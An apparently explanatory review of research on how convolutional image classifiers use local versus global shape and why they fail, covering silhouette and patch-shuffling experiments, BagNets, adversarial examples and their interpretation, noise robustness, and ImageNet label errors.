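VGG-19 recognised two figurines, a shark and a grand piano, but then failed on five more glass pianos of very similar shape. It often named other things made of glass or metal, and its top five labels for a glass peacock included "water jug" and "pitcher". Colour also affected its accuracy on silhouettes, with the number of correct labels falling to seven for white silhouettes on black and to nine for red silhouettes on white.

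The black silhouettes are the closest match to Kubilius and colleagues' experiment, and the results are similar. VGG-19's top answer was right for 30% of them, and its top five included the right answer for 50%, compared with roughly 40% in the earlier study. The dispute is therefore about how to interpret these results. Baker and colleagues propose that the networks recognise short, distinctive pieces of contour. It fits this proposal that VGG-19 recognised 13 of 20 man-made objects but only 7 of 20 animals. The claw alone is enough to identify a hammer, while two animals may differ mostly in proportions, such as the length of the neck relative to the body.

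They also traced the outlines of the 40 silhouettes. This kept the global shape exactly the same, but the number of correct labels fell from 20 to 3. A network that recognized objects by their whole outline might have done better, although outlines also differ from photographs in ways unrelated to shape. On the original outline drawings, "envelope" was VGG-19's first or second answer for 14 of the 40, probably because the drawings consist of thin black lines on white.

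### Rearranging the parts

To separate local from global shape, Baker and colleagues made two altered versions of six silhouettes that VGG-19 had recognised, including a camel, a hammer and a violin. In one version they rearranged the parts, which keeps most of the local contours but destroys the overall shape. In the other they gave the contour a saw-tooth edge, which changes the local contours everywhere but keeps the overall shape. Ten people saw each version, with one second per picture, and wrote down what each picture showed.

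| Version of the six silhouettes | VGG-19, correct label in top five | People |
|---|---|---|
| Parts rearranged | 5 of 6 | 28% |
| Saw-tooth edge | 0 of 6 | 92% |

The 28% is the average of the published results for the six objects, although the paper's text gives 23%. The same people scored 97% on other silhouettes that were intact. VGG-19 missed only one rearranged object, a shirt, though its top five labels included "sweatshirt".

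This striking contrast rests on six pictures and one network. The scoring also favoured VGG-19, which had five guesses to people's one. People could see that something was wrong with the object. One participant described the rearranged violin as pieces of a broken guitar, an answer that isn't on the network's fixed list. Rearrangement had some effect on VGG-19, since the correct label's probability was 2.26 times higher for the intact silhouettes.

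The saw-tooth result is harder to interpret. VGG-19 often labelled these pictures as curly-coated dogs such as poodles, so the jagged edge was strong evidence for a wrong answer. That evidence could have outweighed a representation of the whole shape, just as fur outweighed the ear unit in the first section's invented network. Baker and colleagues recognise that a network may contain shape information that other cues overshadow, which they call the latency problem. Their experiments show that VGG-19 seldom used global shape to choose a label. Showing that it has no access to global shape would require evidence from inside the network.

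### Classifying from small patches

Brendel and Bethge showed how well a network can do without any arrangement at all. In their patch-based networks, called BagNets, the score for a class is the average of the evidence from all the patches:

score_c = (1/P) × Σ_p e_c(p)

Here e_c(p) is the evidence for class c in patch p, and P is the number of patches. If a patch with an ear gives the class "cat" 6 points, a patch of fur gives 3 and a patch of grass gives 0, the score is 9/3 = 3. It would still be 3 if the ear were under the fur or beside the grass, because the order of the terms doesn't change their sum.

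A BagNet classifies an image from small patches and ignores how they are arranged. With patches 33 pixels wide, it put the correct ImageNet label among its top five for 87.6% of photographs, and with 17-pixel patches it matched AlexNet. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2025) reports that the top answer was correct for 41.4% of photographs with 9-pixel patches, 55.1% with 17 and 61.3% with 33. An ordinary ResNet-50 reaches about 76%, so most of the photographs it labels correctly could in principle be recognised without knowing how the patches are arranged.

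The BagNet result seems to clash with Burgert and colleagues' test, in which a standard ResNet-50 kept only 28% of its accuracy when images were cut into a 6 × 6 grid and the pieces shuffled. Those pieces were about 37 pixels wide, slightly larger than a BagNet's 33-pixel patches. If patches of that size are enough to classify an image, shuffling the pieces should barely reduce accuracy.

Part of the answer is that shuffling the pieces of an image breaks up most of a BagNet's patches. The patches overlap and can start anywhere, so most of them cross the fixed borders between pieces. A 33-pixel patch fits inside a 37-pixel piece in only 37 − 33 + 1 = 5 positions across and 5 down. That makes 25 positions per piece and 900 in all 36 pieces, out of 192 × 192 = 36,864 positions in the whole image. Shuffling therefore leaves only about 2% of the possible 33-pixel patches untouched.

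| Patch width | Top answer correct on ImageNet | Patches that a 6 × 6 shuffle leaves whole |
|---|---|---|
| 9 pixels | 41.4% | about 65% |
| 17 pixels | 55.1% | about 37% |
| 33 pixels | 61.3% | about 2% |

A 6 × 6 shuffle damages local evidence as well as arrangement, and it adds artificial edges wherever two pieces meet. Many of the damaged patches may still be useful, though, because they contain only a thin strip from another piece.

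Evidence can also be sufficient for one network without being what another network uses. Suppose that an ordinary network recognises bicycles by their wheels, which are 60 pixels wide in a typical photograph. A BagNet never has a whole wheel in one patch, so it learns to recognise spokes and short pieces of tyre. Both networks label the photographs correctly, but if someone cuts every wheel into pieces, the ordinary network loses its evidence, because whole wheels worked well enough that it had no need to learn about spokes.

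BagNets therefore show that small patches contain enough information to classify most of ImageNet's photographs, but not that a ResNet-50 uses only that information. The shuffling result suggests that it uses larger structures, though these may not be very large, since the same ResNet-50 kept most of its accuracy when the pieces were about a third of the image's width.

### Arrangement up to an intermediate scale

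Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck (*A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks*, 2023) avoided the artificial edges by shuffling a network's activations instead of its input. They trained a base network with small receptive fields, froze it, and then trained a second network on its feature maps. This second network could combine features from anywhere in the image.

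In one condition, the feature maps kept their layout. In another, the researchers randomly rearranged the positions of the activations, in the same way for every image. This leaves each local feature intact but puts features from unrelated parts of the picture next to each other. A convolutional filter uses the same weights everywhere, so it can't easily learn to undo the rearrangement. If the second network gains nothing from the arrangement of features, it should do equally well in both conditions.

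Farahat and colleagues trained separate networks on 75,471 hand-drawn sketches in 125 classes, 37,322 photographs of animals in 50 classes, and ImageNet. The base networks had receptive fields 11, 23, 47, 95 or 227 pixels wide. When the receptive fields were small, adding a second network improved accuracy greatly on the sketches but only a little on the photographs. Rearranging the activations reduced the gain on the sketches and eliminated it on both collections of photographs. In a control experiment, a second network with filters one position wide, which can't combine neighbouring features, improved accuracy only slightly, so the extra layers alone don't explain the gain.

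In a second set of networks, trained with the normal layout, the activations were shuffled only during testing. Accuracy fell sharply on the sketches, less on ImageNet and only a little on the animals. Shuffling activations among neighbouring positions reduced accuracy much less, so most of the loss came from breaking up relations between distant features.

Reliance on arrangement also varied between ImageNet classes. Farahat and colleagues divided each class's score after shuffling by its score before, so that 1 would mean no effect. With the 11-pixel base network, this ratio ranged from 0.05 to 0.91. Shuffling had the least effect on classes with a characteristic surface, such as zebra, brain coral and rapeseed, and the most on classes such as water tower, electric locomotive and horse cart. A single answer for the whole network is therefore misleading, because it may need arrangement to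 recognize a locomotive but not a zebra.

But the arrangements that mattered were fairly small. Even on the sketches, increasing the base network's receptive field beyond 47 pixels made little difference. A 47-pixel square covers about 4.4% of a 224 × 224 image. Farahat and colleagues conclude that the networks use arrangement to build features of intermediate size, and they found no evidence that the networks capture an object's global shape.

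Intermediate features may be the most useful for classification. A complete outline of a horse is very reliable evidence of a horse, but it changes whenever the horse moves. A short edge appears in nearly every picture, whether or not the picture shows a horse. The side view of a horse's head is a good compromise because it appears in many pictures of horses and few others.

In another test, the researchers looked for the smallest part of an image that a network could still recognise. They cropped an image to 75% of its width and height from each corner, enlarged the crops and repeated the process for as long as the network gave the correct label. Networks with larger receptive fields could recognise smaller crops. The 227-pixel network needed only a zebra's face or some of its stripes, while the 11-pixel network needed more of the image, especially in sketches. A large receptive field had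 evidently helped the network learn distinctive parts. However, the network may still use the rest of the zebra when it is visible, even if a small crop is enough for recognition.

The results on sketches come from networks trained on sketches, so they show what convolutional networks can learn. Training only on photographs does much less to make a network learn the arrangement of contours.

### Two animals from the same sixteen patches

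In *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape perception*, Baker and Elder (2022) used a larger set of rearranged pictures. They changed animal silhouettes to disrupt the arrangement but preserve local features. The dataset, *Deep Learning Models Fail to Capture the Holistic Nature of Human Shape Perception* (Baker, 2022), lists the versions as whole, fragmented and Frankenstein. To make a Frankenstein, the researchers cut a silhouette in half horizontally, flipped the lower half and rejoined the halves. According to EEDesignIt's *Brightest AI Models Don't Match Human Visual Processing*, these figures confused people but not the networks.

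This agrees with the test on six silhouettes, but Doshi and colleagues point out that flipping half of a symmetrical shape changes nothing, and that a black silhouette can hide subtle differences in arrangement. Such tests are also hard to interpret. A network that labels a Frankenstein bear "bear" is insensitive to the change, but the label isn't obviously wrong, because the picture is made of bear parts.

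Doshi and colleagues removed this ambiguity by making pairs of pictures in which the same patches form two different animals. In one pair, 16 square patches in a 4 × 4 grid show a wolf, and the same patches in another order show an elephant, so the correct label depends only on the arrangement.

A diffusion model generated the pairs by turning random noise into pictures in many small steps, following text descriptions. At each step, it calculated how to make the picture look more like a wolf. It also rearranged the patches, calculated how to make the result look more like an elephant, and put the patches back in their original order. It then combined the two changes, so the same patches gradually formed a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other. The descriptions asked for black paint on a grey background, which kept the surface the same for every animal.

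A network gets credit for a pair only if it labels both pictures correctly. The Configural Shape Score is the share of pairs for which it does so:

CSS = (1/N) × Σ_i [f(x_i1) = y_i1 and f(x_i2) = y_i2]

Here N is the number of pairs, x_i1 and x_i2 are the two pictures in pair i, y_i1 and y_i2 are their correct labels, and f is the network's answer. The bracket equals 1 if both answers are correct and 0 otherwise. There are nine possible animals, so a network that guesses each picture independently has a 1/9 × 1/9 = 1/81 chance of getting a pair right, or about 1.2%.

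This is a demanding score. If a network labelled 41% of the pictures correctly and its successes were independent, it would get both pictures right in only 0.41² of the pairs, or about 17%. A network that just added up evidence from the 16 patches would give both pictures the same label, so it would never get both right and would score 0%, which is worse than guessing.

Doshi and colleagues tested 86 trained networks on 72 pairs, few enough that sampling error matters. The standard error of a score p is √(p × (1 − p) / 72), or 4.4 percentage points for a score of 16.7%. The table gives the scores of several networks, with the numbers of pairs and the standard errors calculated from them.

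| Network | Pairs correct, out of 72 | Score | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | 2 | 2.8% | 1.9 |
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | 1 | 1.4% | 1.4 |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 4 | 5.6% | 2.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 12 | 16.7% | 4.4 |
| Vision transformer trained on labels | 17 | 23.6% | 5.0 |
| DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels | 44 | 61.1% | 5.7 |
| SigLIP, a vision transformer trained on images and text | 56 | 77.8% | 4.9 |

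The highest-scoring networks did nearly as well as people, who saw each picture for 750 milliseconds and chose from nine icons. Doshi and colleagues also made a larger set of 1,440 pairs, and the 86 networks' scores on the two sets had a correlation of 0.99. The overall ranking is therefore reliable, although small differences between networks on the original 72 pairs are not.

ResNet-50's 12 pairs are far more than the one expected from guessing. This is evidence against the strongest version of Baker and colleagues' conclusion, because a network with no sensitivity to arrangement should not do so well. But ResNet-50 might not need the whole outline for this, since rearranging the patches also changes the contours that form where two patches meet. Doshi and colleagues argue that the BagNets rule out a strategy based on these junctions, because BagNets process such details and score close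 to chance. That is convincing for junctions up to 33 pixels wide, but each patch is 64 pixels wide, and a contour that runs 80 pixels across a border could help ResNet-50 but be too large for any BagNet. Sensitivity to arrangements of intermediate size, as in Farahat and colleagues' study, might be enough to explain the 17%.

Doshi and colleagues also compared activations inside the networks, which helps show whether ResNet-50 represents the arrangement without using it. They measured how similar a layer's activations were for pairs of pictures with the same patches but different animals, and for pairs with the same animal but different patches. In EVA-CLIP, a vision transformer trained on images and text that also scored 77.8%, shared patches affected similarity more in the early layers, and the animal affected it more in the late ones. In ResNet-50, shared patches had the larger effect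 in every layer, and the animal had only a slight effect at the very end. This measure covers a whole layer at once, so it could miss a few units that track the arrangement.

### Training and architecture

SigLIP and the vision transformer trained on labels have almost the same ImageNet accuracy, 75.0% and 76.4%, but they score 77.8% and 23.6% on the pairs. That 54-point difference is more than seven times its standard error of about 7 points, too large to be a sampling accident. ImageNet accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a network uses arrangement. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because SigLIP chose among written descriptions of the nine animals, while the vision transformer's answers came from its ImageNet classes.

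By contrast, the vision transformer trained on labels beat ResNet-50 by only 7 points, about the standard error of that difference, so replacing convolution with attention did not clearly help by itself. Other changes to the transformer helped more. Versions that encode patch positions relative to one another, instead of giving each position its own learned code, scored between 39% and 53% when also trained on labels.

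Methods that raise shape bias were much less effective. Training on stylised images, training on adversarial examples and keeping only the strongest activations in each layer all made networks prefer shape to texture in the conflict test, but none of them improved the score on the pairs much. This supports the suspicion that a network can follow shape in the conflict test by using local contours.

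Doshi and colleagues attribute the high scores mainly to training objectives that connect parts of an image with the whole. DINOv2, for example, learns to produce similar outputs for a small crop and a larger view of the same photograph. If they are right, a convolutional network might also score well after similar training. But all the top networks in the study are transformers, and none of its convolutional networks was trained on captioned images, so the study can't separate the effect of training from that of architecture.

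## Errors caused by small or low-level changes to an image

The strongest case for claim (b), that mistakes start at the low-level stage, comes from changes that people don't notice, unlike repainting an image or shuffling its pieces. If every pixel in a picture of a dog becomes very slightly lighter or darker, a person still sees a dog. If a network now calls it an ostrich, its label seems to depend on the pixels instead of the dog.

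Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed that networks make such mistakes. They took photographs that AlexNet had labelled correctly and looked for the smallest change that would produce a wrong label of their choice:

minimise ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r) = l

Here x is the photograph, r is the change, ‖r‖ is its size, f is the network's answer and l is the wrong label. The exact minimum is hard to compute, so the researchers approximated it. In a set of randomly chosen photographs, AlexNet labelled every altered version "ostrich". The average change was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image.

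Random changes to an image do much less harm than changes designed to fool the network. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to pictures of handwritten digits, which made the digits hard for people to read, but a network still classified 51% of them correctly. When the changes were designed to fool the network, a standard deviation of about 0.06 was enough to make it misclassify every digit.

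Changes designed to cause errors in one network also cause errors in others, though less often. Szegedy and colleagues trained two digit-recognition networks on separate halves of the data. Changes designed for one network caused errors on 5.9% of images in the other, and this rose to 43% when the changes were scaled up to a standard deviation of 0.1. Random noise of that size caused errors on only 2.7%. These networks were not convolutional, but later experiments found the same effect in convolutional ones.

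### Why tiny changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained the effect with a classifier that computes one weighted sum of the pixel values. Suppose someone may change each value by at most ε. To raise the score as much as possible, they increase every value that has a positive weight and decrease every value that has a negative one. Each change then pushes the score in the same direction, and the total shift is

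shift = ε × m × n

where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of values.

A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. If a label's score is a weighted sum of these values and the average weight has a size of 0.01, changing each value by one brightness step, or 1/255, shifts the score by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9, when all the changes push it in the same direction. If the signs of the changes are random, most of them cancel, and the typical shift for weights of equal size is √150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 0.015. In a softmax, raising one label's score by 5.9 while the others stay the same multiplies its odds by about 365, whereas a rise of 0.015 increases them by 1.5%.

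A deep network isn't a single weighted sum, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks built from ReLUs and similar parts behave almost linearly over short distances. If so, an attacker can find a harmful change in one step:

x_new = x + ε × sign(∂J/∂x)

J is the error formula used in training, and the sign is +1 or −1 for each pixel value. With ε = 0.1, this method made a convolutional network mislabel 87% of the images in a preprocessed version of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The network gave its wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%.

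The same method can produce images for adversarial training, in which a network learns the correct labels of images altered to fool it. For a network that reads digits, this training lowered the error on one-step attacks from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same maximum size left the error at 86% or more. This is expected under the linear account, because random changes rarely line up with the weights.

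*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) challenges the linear account's main assumption, that the network is linear between a photograph and its altered version. A ReLU network is exactly linear within small regions of the space of possible images, and its slopes change at the borders between regions. The path from a photograph to its altered version crosses many borders, more than a path in a random direction does, so the network isn't linear over these distances. The success of the one-step method still suggests that a linear approximation is good enough to find harmful changes, perhaps because crossing a border alters the slope only slightly.

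### What "Potemkin village" meant

Goodfellow and colleagues concluded from such failures that classifiers "are not learning the true underlying concepts" behind the labels. They compared these classifiers to a Potemkin village, a row of false fronts, because the classifiers work well on naturally occurring images but fail on adversarial examples, which lie outside that set.

A deep network's vulnerability to small changes to an image doesn't by itself show that its low-level stage is at fault. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that linear classifiers, which have no hidden layers, have the same problem. One such classifier separated handwritten 3s from 7s with a single weighted sum, and altering the images with their method raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

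### Learning from images that look mislabelled

The comparison to false fronts does not explain what the tiny changes contain. They could be meaningless noise that triggers a flaw in one network, or they could contain patterns that actually help distinguish ostriches from dogs.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines a feature's usefulness separately from its robustness to attack. For two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if the average of y × f(x) over images x is positive. It is robust if that average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to each image. Suppose that one feature is +1 for cats (y = +1) and −1 for dogs (y = −1), another is +0.05 for cats and −0.05 for dogs, and an attacker can shift either feature by up to 0.1. The first stays at or above 0.9 for cats and at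 or below −0.9 for dogs, so it is robust. The second can fall to −0.05 for cats and rise to +0.05 for dogs, so it is useful but non-robust.

To test whether networks rely on non-robust features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which almost every label looks wrong:

1. They trained an ordinary network on correctly labelled photographs.
2. They chose a wrong class for each photograph, such as "cat" for a dog.
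3. They changed the photograph very slightly until the network answered "cat".
4. They put the changed photograph, which still looked like a dog, into a new training set with the label "cat".

They chose the wrong class at random in one version of this set and by a fixed rule in another, so that all dogs were labelled "cat" and all cats were labelled, say, "deer". They then trained a second network from scratch on each version and tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels. The table shows the accuracy on unaltered photographs from CIFAR-10 and from Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes.

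| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, wrong labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, wrong labels chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

In the training set in the last row, everything that looks like a cat is labeled "deer", so a network that learned only from visible features would call a real cat a deer. Yet the second network labeled 43.7% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. It must have learned the imperceptible "cat" patterns in the altered images of dogs, and those patterns must also occur in real photographs of cats. This is why Ilyas and colleagues call them features of the data instead of noise.

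They also ran the reverse experiment, using an adversarially trained network to make new images that kept the features this network used and made other features useless for predicting the label. Ordinary training on those images produced a network with good accuracy both on unaltered photographs and under attack. The training images therefore contribute to the weakness, along with the network's design and the way it learns.

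These results support part of the low-level view, because they show that networks can classify photographs using patterns that people don't see. But a feature can be non-robust, meaning easily reversed, without being computable from a small patch. It could depend on pixels spread over the whole image. A local feature, such as a thick black edge, could also be robust.

### Objections and replies

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, pointed out that the tiny changes might contain faint robust features. When labels are random, visible features start out uncorrelated with them, so even faint cat features added to images labelled "cat" could teach the second network something about ordinary cats. Goh tested this with a linear classifier that could use only robust features. After training on the set with random labels, it reached 23.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so leakage explains at least some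 of that result. After training on the set with the fixed rule, it reached 6.8%, which is worse than guessing. Goh therefore considers the fixed-rule result much more reliable.

Another critic, Eric Wallace, suggested that the second network learns by a kind of distillation, copying the first network's behaviour through its labels. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues answered in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) that the second network can't be copying weights, since the experiment also works when the two networks have different architectures. If it is copying features, they said, that fits their own hypothesis, because a network that copied useless features would perform badly on new photographs.

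The most serious objection came from Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. He looked for changes that fool one network but leave ten others, trained on the same task, with the correct answer:

loss = L(f, x, wrong label) + average of L(f_i, x, correct label)

Here L is the error for a given label, f is the network under attack, and the average is over the ten other networks f_i. Minimising this sum removes any pattern that would also raise the other networks' scores for the wrong class. Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-rule experiment on CIFAR-10, changing each pixel value by up to 8/255.

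| Type of change | Fools a newly trained network | Second network gives the correct label | Second network follows the fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard attack | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

The second network learned almost nothing from the changes his attack made. It relied on the visible content instead and labeled cats "deer", following the fixed rule used to label its training images. Both attacks fooled the original network more than 98% of the time. So some adversarial examples exploit a flaw in one network and contain no useful features.

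Engstrom and colleagues accepted this and said they had never claimed that useful features cause all adversarial examples. They argued that repairing flaws in the networks won't be enough, because the useful but fragile patterns will remain. They also pointed out that Nakkiran's changes rarely transfer to new networks, which fits their view that changes transfer when networks share features.

Nakkiran's results for the standard attack weaken a stronger claim in the original paper, that networks can prefer non-robust features to visible ones. His second network followed the visible content more often than the hidden patterns, by 40.4% to 23.7%. When he limited the overall size of the change instead of the change to each value, the hidden patterns had slightly more influence, by 33.2% to 27.3%. Networks can learn from both, and which has more influence seems to depend on how the experimenter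 makes the changes.

### Where the error grows

To settle claim (b), researchers need to know what happens between the changed pixels and the wrong label. Szegedy and colleagues calculated how much each AlexNet layer could enlarge a small change in its input. The upper limit was a factor of 2.75 for the first layer and between 7 and 11 for each of the other four convolutional layers. Multiplying the limits for all eight layers, and ignoring AlexNet's normalisation steps, gives a factor of about 790,000. Real changes may grow much less. The first layer could contribute to the instability, but most of the possible growth comes after it.

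Engstrom and colleagues measured the growth more directly while investigating why style transfer works better with some networks than others:

R = (largest change that a small alteration causes in a layer's output) / (typical distance between the outputs for two different images)

Suppose a layer's outputs for two unrelated photographs are typically 10 units apart. If the worst small alteration to a photograph of a dog moves the output by 1 unit, R is 0.1 and the layer still represents the altered dog much like the original. If it moves the output by 9 units, R is 0.9 and the altered dog is almost as far from the original as an unrelated photograph is. The first few layers of VGG-16 and AlexNet were almost as robust to small alterations as those of an adversarially trained ResNet-50, but their later layers were not. So the early layers of VGG-16 and AlexNet represent the altered image much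 like the original, and the error develops in later layers.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) proposes a mechanism for this growth. Features in superposition share units, so their directions overlap. Suppose the direction for "ostrich" overlaps by 0.1 with those of 50 unrelated features. Activating one of these features by 0.1 adds only 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 to "ostrich", but activating all 50 by that amount adds 0.5. Ordinary photographs rarely activate so many overlapping features together, but an attacker can choose a change to the image that does. The unwanted activations then enter the next layer, where overlap between features can add to the error again.

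In small artificial networks, Gorton and Lewis found that more superposition made attacks more effective and that adversarial training reduced superposition. For ResNet-18 they could test only the second effect. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of adversarially trained versions more accurately, which is indirect evidence of less superposition.

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) connects this mechanism with non-robust features. Elimadi gave a small network 30 strong features and 70 weak ones to store in 20 units. Adversarial training made the network drop all 70 weak features and keep the 30 strong ones. This result is unsurprising because the weak features were only one-thirtieth as strong, and Elimadi notes that it still needs testing in realistic networks.

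An adversarial error therefore starts with a low-level change, but the mistake need not occur in the early layers. Claim (b) fits best when an early layer can't tell apart two images that need different labels. In an adversarial pair, the two images need the same label, and later layers amplify the difference between them. In VGG-16 and AlexNet, the early layers seem to keep the information that the picture shows a dog. A defender of claim (b) could reasonably reply that early layers should filter out changes people can't see, but that flaw would make the early layers only part of the cause.

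Researchers have also tested which layers to change during adversarial training. In a small digit-recognition network, Szegedy and colleagues found that training on changes to the higher layers seemed more useful than training on changes to the input or lower layers. Goodfellow and colleagues usually got better results by changing the input, at least in networks whose activations have no upper limit. Neither experiment settles the question for large convolutional networks.

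### Noise, blur and other distortions

Noise and blur are common in ordinary life, unlike adversarial changes. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) compared people with three convolutional networks, ResNet-152, VGG-19 and GoogLeNet, on twelve kinds of distortion. People saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose from 16 categories. Most experiments had only five or six participants, but they gave 82,880 answers in total.

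People and networks did about equally well on greyscale images and images with reversed colours. People did slightly better at low contrast, and clearly better with random noise, blur, rotation and several other distortions. As the images got worse, the networks' mistakes also became concentrated in fewer categories. Under strong noise, ResNet-152 answered "bottle" almost every time, while people spread their answers fairly evenly over the categories. *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017) suggests that networks may treat the noise as part of the object's texture, whereas people see it as a layer in front of the object.

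Geirhos and colleagues then trained versions of ResNet-50 from scratch on distorted images. These networks did better than people on the distortion they had trained on but very poorly on others. For example, salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white, while uniform noise makes each pixel randomly lighter or darker. The two look much alike to people, but a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise did no better than guessing on images with uniform noise.

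The networks' success on familiar noise shows that the noisy images still contain enough information to identify the objects, and that convolutional layers can extract it. Their failure on unfamiliar noise shows that they learned to handle one particular disturbance, not disturbances in general. This is evidence against a stable high-level representation, but it doesn't show which layer fails. When the noise is unfamiliar, the early filters may discard the information needed to identify the object, or later layers may misclassify the filters' output. Retraining only the later layers on the new noise would help to distinguish these two explanations.

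### Visible changes with the same effect

People can easily see and describe some changes that fool a network. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) made such changes with a generative network, which turns internal activations into realistic pictures. They adjusted those activations instead of individual pixels, then pasted the resulting patch over a sixteenth of each photograph. They searched for patches that would fool the network in many photographs and positions.

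A patch designed to make ResNet-50 label bees as flies contained coloured circles. Casper and colleagues guessed that the network associated such circles with flies, and tested this by pasting a picture of a traffic light into a photograph of a bee. The network gave "bee" a probability of 55% for the original photograph and "fly" a probability of 97% for the altered one.

This error comes from the association between circles and flies, and nothing about it suggests a failure of low-level vision. The traffic light is plainly visible, and the early layers correctly respond to its circles. CLIP makes a similar mistake when it treats a handwritten word as the thing the word names. This one example shows that someone can find such an association, describe it in words and confirm it with an ordinary picture, but not how common such associations are.

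The network can also base its classification on features a person wouldn't expect. When Casper and colleagues used small natural pictures of the target class as patches, the network gave that class an average probability of only 0.24%. The designed patches worked far better, even though the network didn't assign them to the target class when they were shown alone.

### Whether people sense the same patterns

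Adversarial patterns may be less alien than they seem if people respond to them too. Zhou and Firestone (2019) asked people to guess which label a machine had given to adversarial images, including abstract designs and patterns that look like static. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) cites evidence that people agreed with the machine's labels well above chance on images made by two methods.

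Dujmović and colleagues (2020) reanalysed Zhou and Firestone's data and ran new experiments. They found much weaker agreement between people and networks, and none for some kinds of adversarial image. The agreement also varied with the choice of images and the design of the test. The design matters because a person can match a label to a picture without seeing the object in it. For example, someone who must choose between "baseball" and "broccoli" for a white pattern with red curves will probably pick "baseball" because the colours fit.

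Other experiments used photographs with small changes, which are closer to the examples that started the debate. Elsayed and colleagues (2018) showed people altered photographs for less than a tenth of a second and found that changes designed to fool several networks also influenced people's choices. Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) gave people more time to look at two slightly altered versions of the same photograph and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. People chose the version altered towards "cat" more often than they would by chance.

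These effects are real but small. A person who leans slightly towards one version when asked about cats still sees the original object, while the network gives the image a new label with high confidence. People may therefore be sensitive to some of the same patterns but give them much less weight than networks do. This fits the view that some adversarial changes contain genuine features of the target class.

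### How robust networks are in 2026

Adversarial training has made convolutional networks much harder to fool, but they are still far easier to fool than people. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested networks from a public ranking of robust classifiers on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. An attacker could change each pixel value by up to 4/255, or about four brightness steps. The table gives the results for some of the networks under AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks, with the years taken from the networks' names.

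| Network | Type | Unaltered images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet-50 (2020) | Convolutional | 70.5% | 40.0% |
| Wide ResNet-50 (2024) | Convolutional | 69.6% | 42.4% |
| ConvNeXt-S (2023) | Convolutional | 75.0% | 53.6% |
| ViT-S (2023) | Transformer with convolutional first layers | 73.4% | 49.5% |
| Swin-B (2024) | Transformer | 79.1% | 53.1% |

With 1,000 images, each score under attack has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the scores of ConvNeXt-S and Swin-B are practically equal. The scores also depend on the attack. ConvNeXt-S scored 56.1% against a simpler attack with 100 steps, and an attack stronger than AutoAttack might lower its score further.

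The transformers in this comparison have no clear advantage over the best convolutional network, so convolution is unlikely to be the main cause of these errors. Even ConvNeXt-S, which labels three quarters of the unaltered photographs correctly, drops by more than 21 percentage points in accuracy after changes of at most four brightness steps.

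## Mistakes on ordinary photographs

A network can misclassify an unaltered photograph. Khurshudov (2015), in *Suddenly, a leopard print sofa appears…*, gave a picture of a leopard-print sofa to CaffeNet, a convolutional network similar to AlexNet. CaffeNet classified it as class 290, which is "jaguar" in ImageNet's standard numbering. Online recognition services from Clarifai, Wolfram, Microsoft and Google also got it wrong, at least after he turned the sofa by 90 degrees.

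Khurshudov explains that spots are an easy way to tell big cats apart. A jaguar's spots form large rosettes with a dot inside, a leopard's form smaller rosettes, and a cheetah's are plain. The spots are also visible in almost any pose, unlike the outline of the body. Leopard-print sofas are so rare in the training images that relying on spots causes almost no errors there. If a training set had 99 leopards and one such sofa, always answering "leopard" would be wrong only 1% of the time.

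The sofa shows that spots can outweigh the shape of a whole piece of furniture. It is weak evidence for claim (b), that mistakes start at the low-level stage (see the first section). One sofa can't support Khurshudov's conclusion that convolutional networks learn nothing about the structure of objects, and the car detector in InceptionV1 is a counterexample, because its weights favour images with windows positioned above wheels.

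A single case can't show how common such mistakes are either, especially if someone chose it because they expected the network to fail. A network could mislabel every leopard-print sofa and still have an error rate close to zero on ordinary photographs. To estimate how often these mistakes occur, researchers have to sort all the mistakes a network makes on a large set of pictures that nobody picked for their difficulty.

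### Audits of ImageNet mistakes

Many apparent mistakes are errors in the labels. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the 50,000 photographs that researchers normally use to test ImageNet networks. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, 33.3% of the photographs showed objects from more than one class, and 3.8% showed nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. One photograph labelled "pier" shows a suspension bridge and a cliff, so a network that answers "suspension bridge" is marked wrong.

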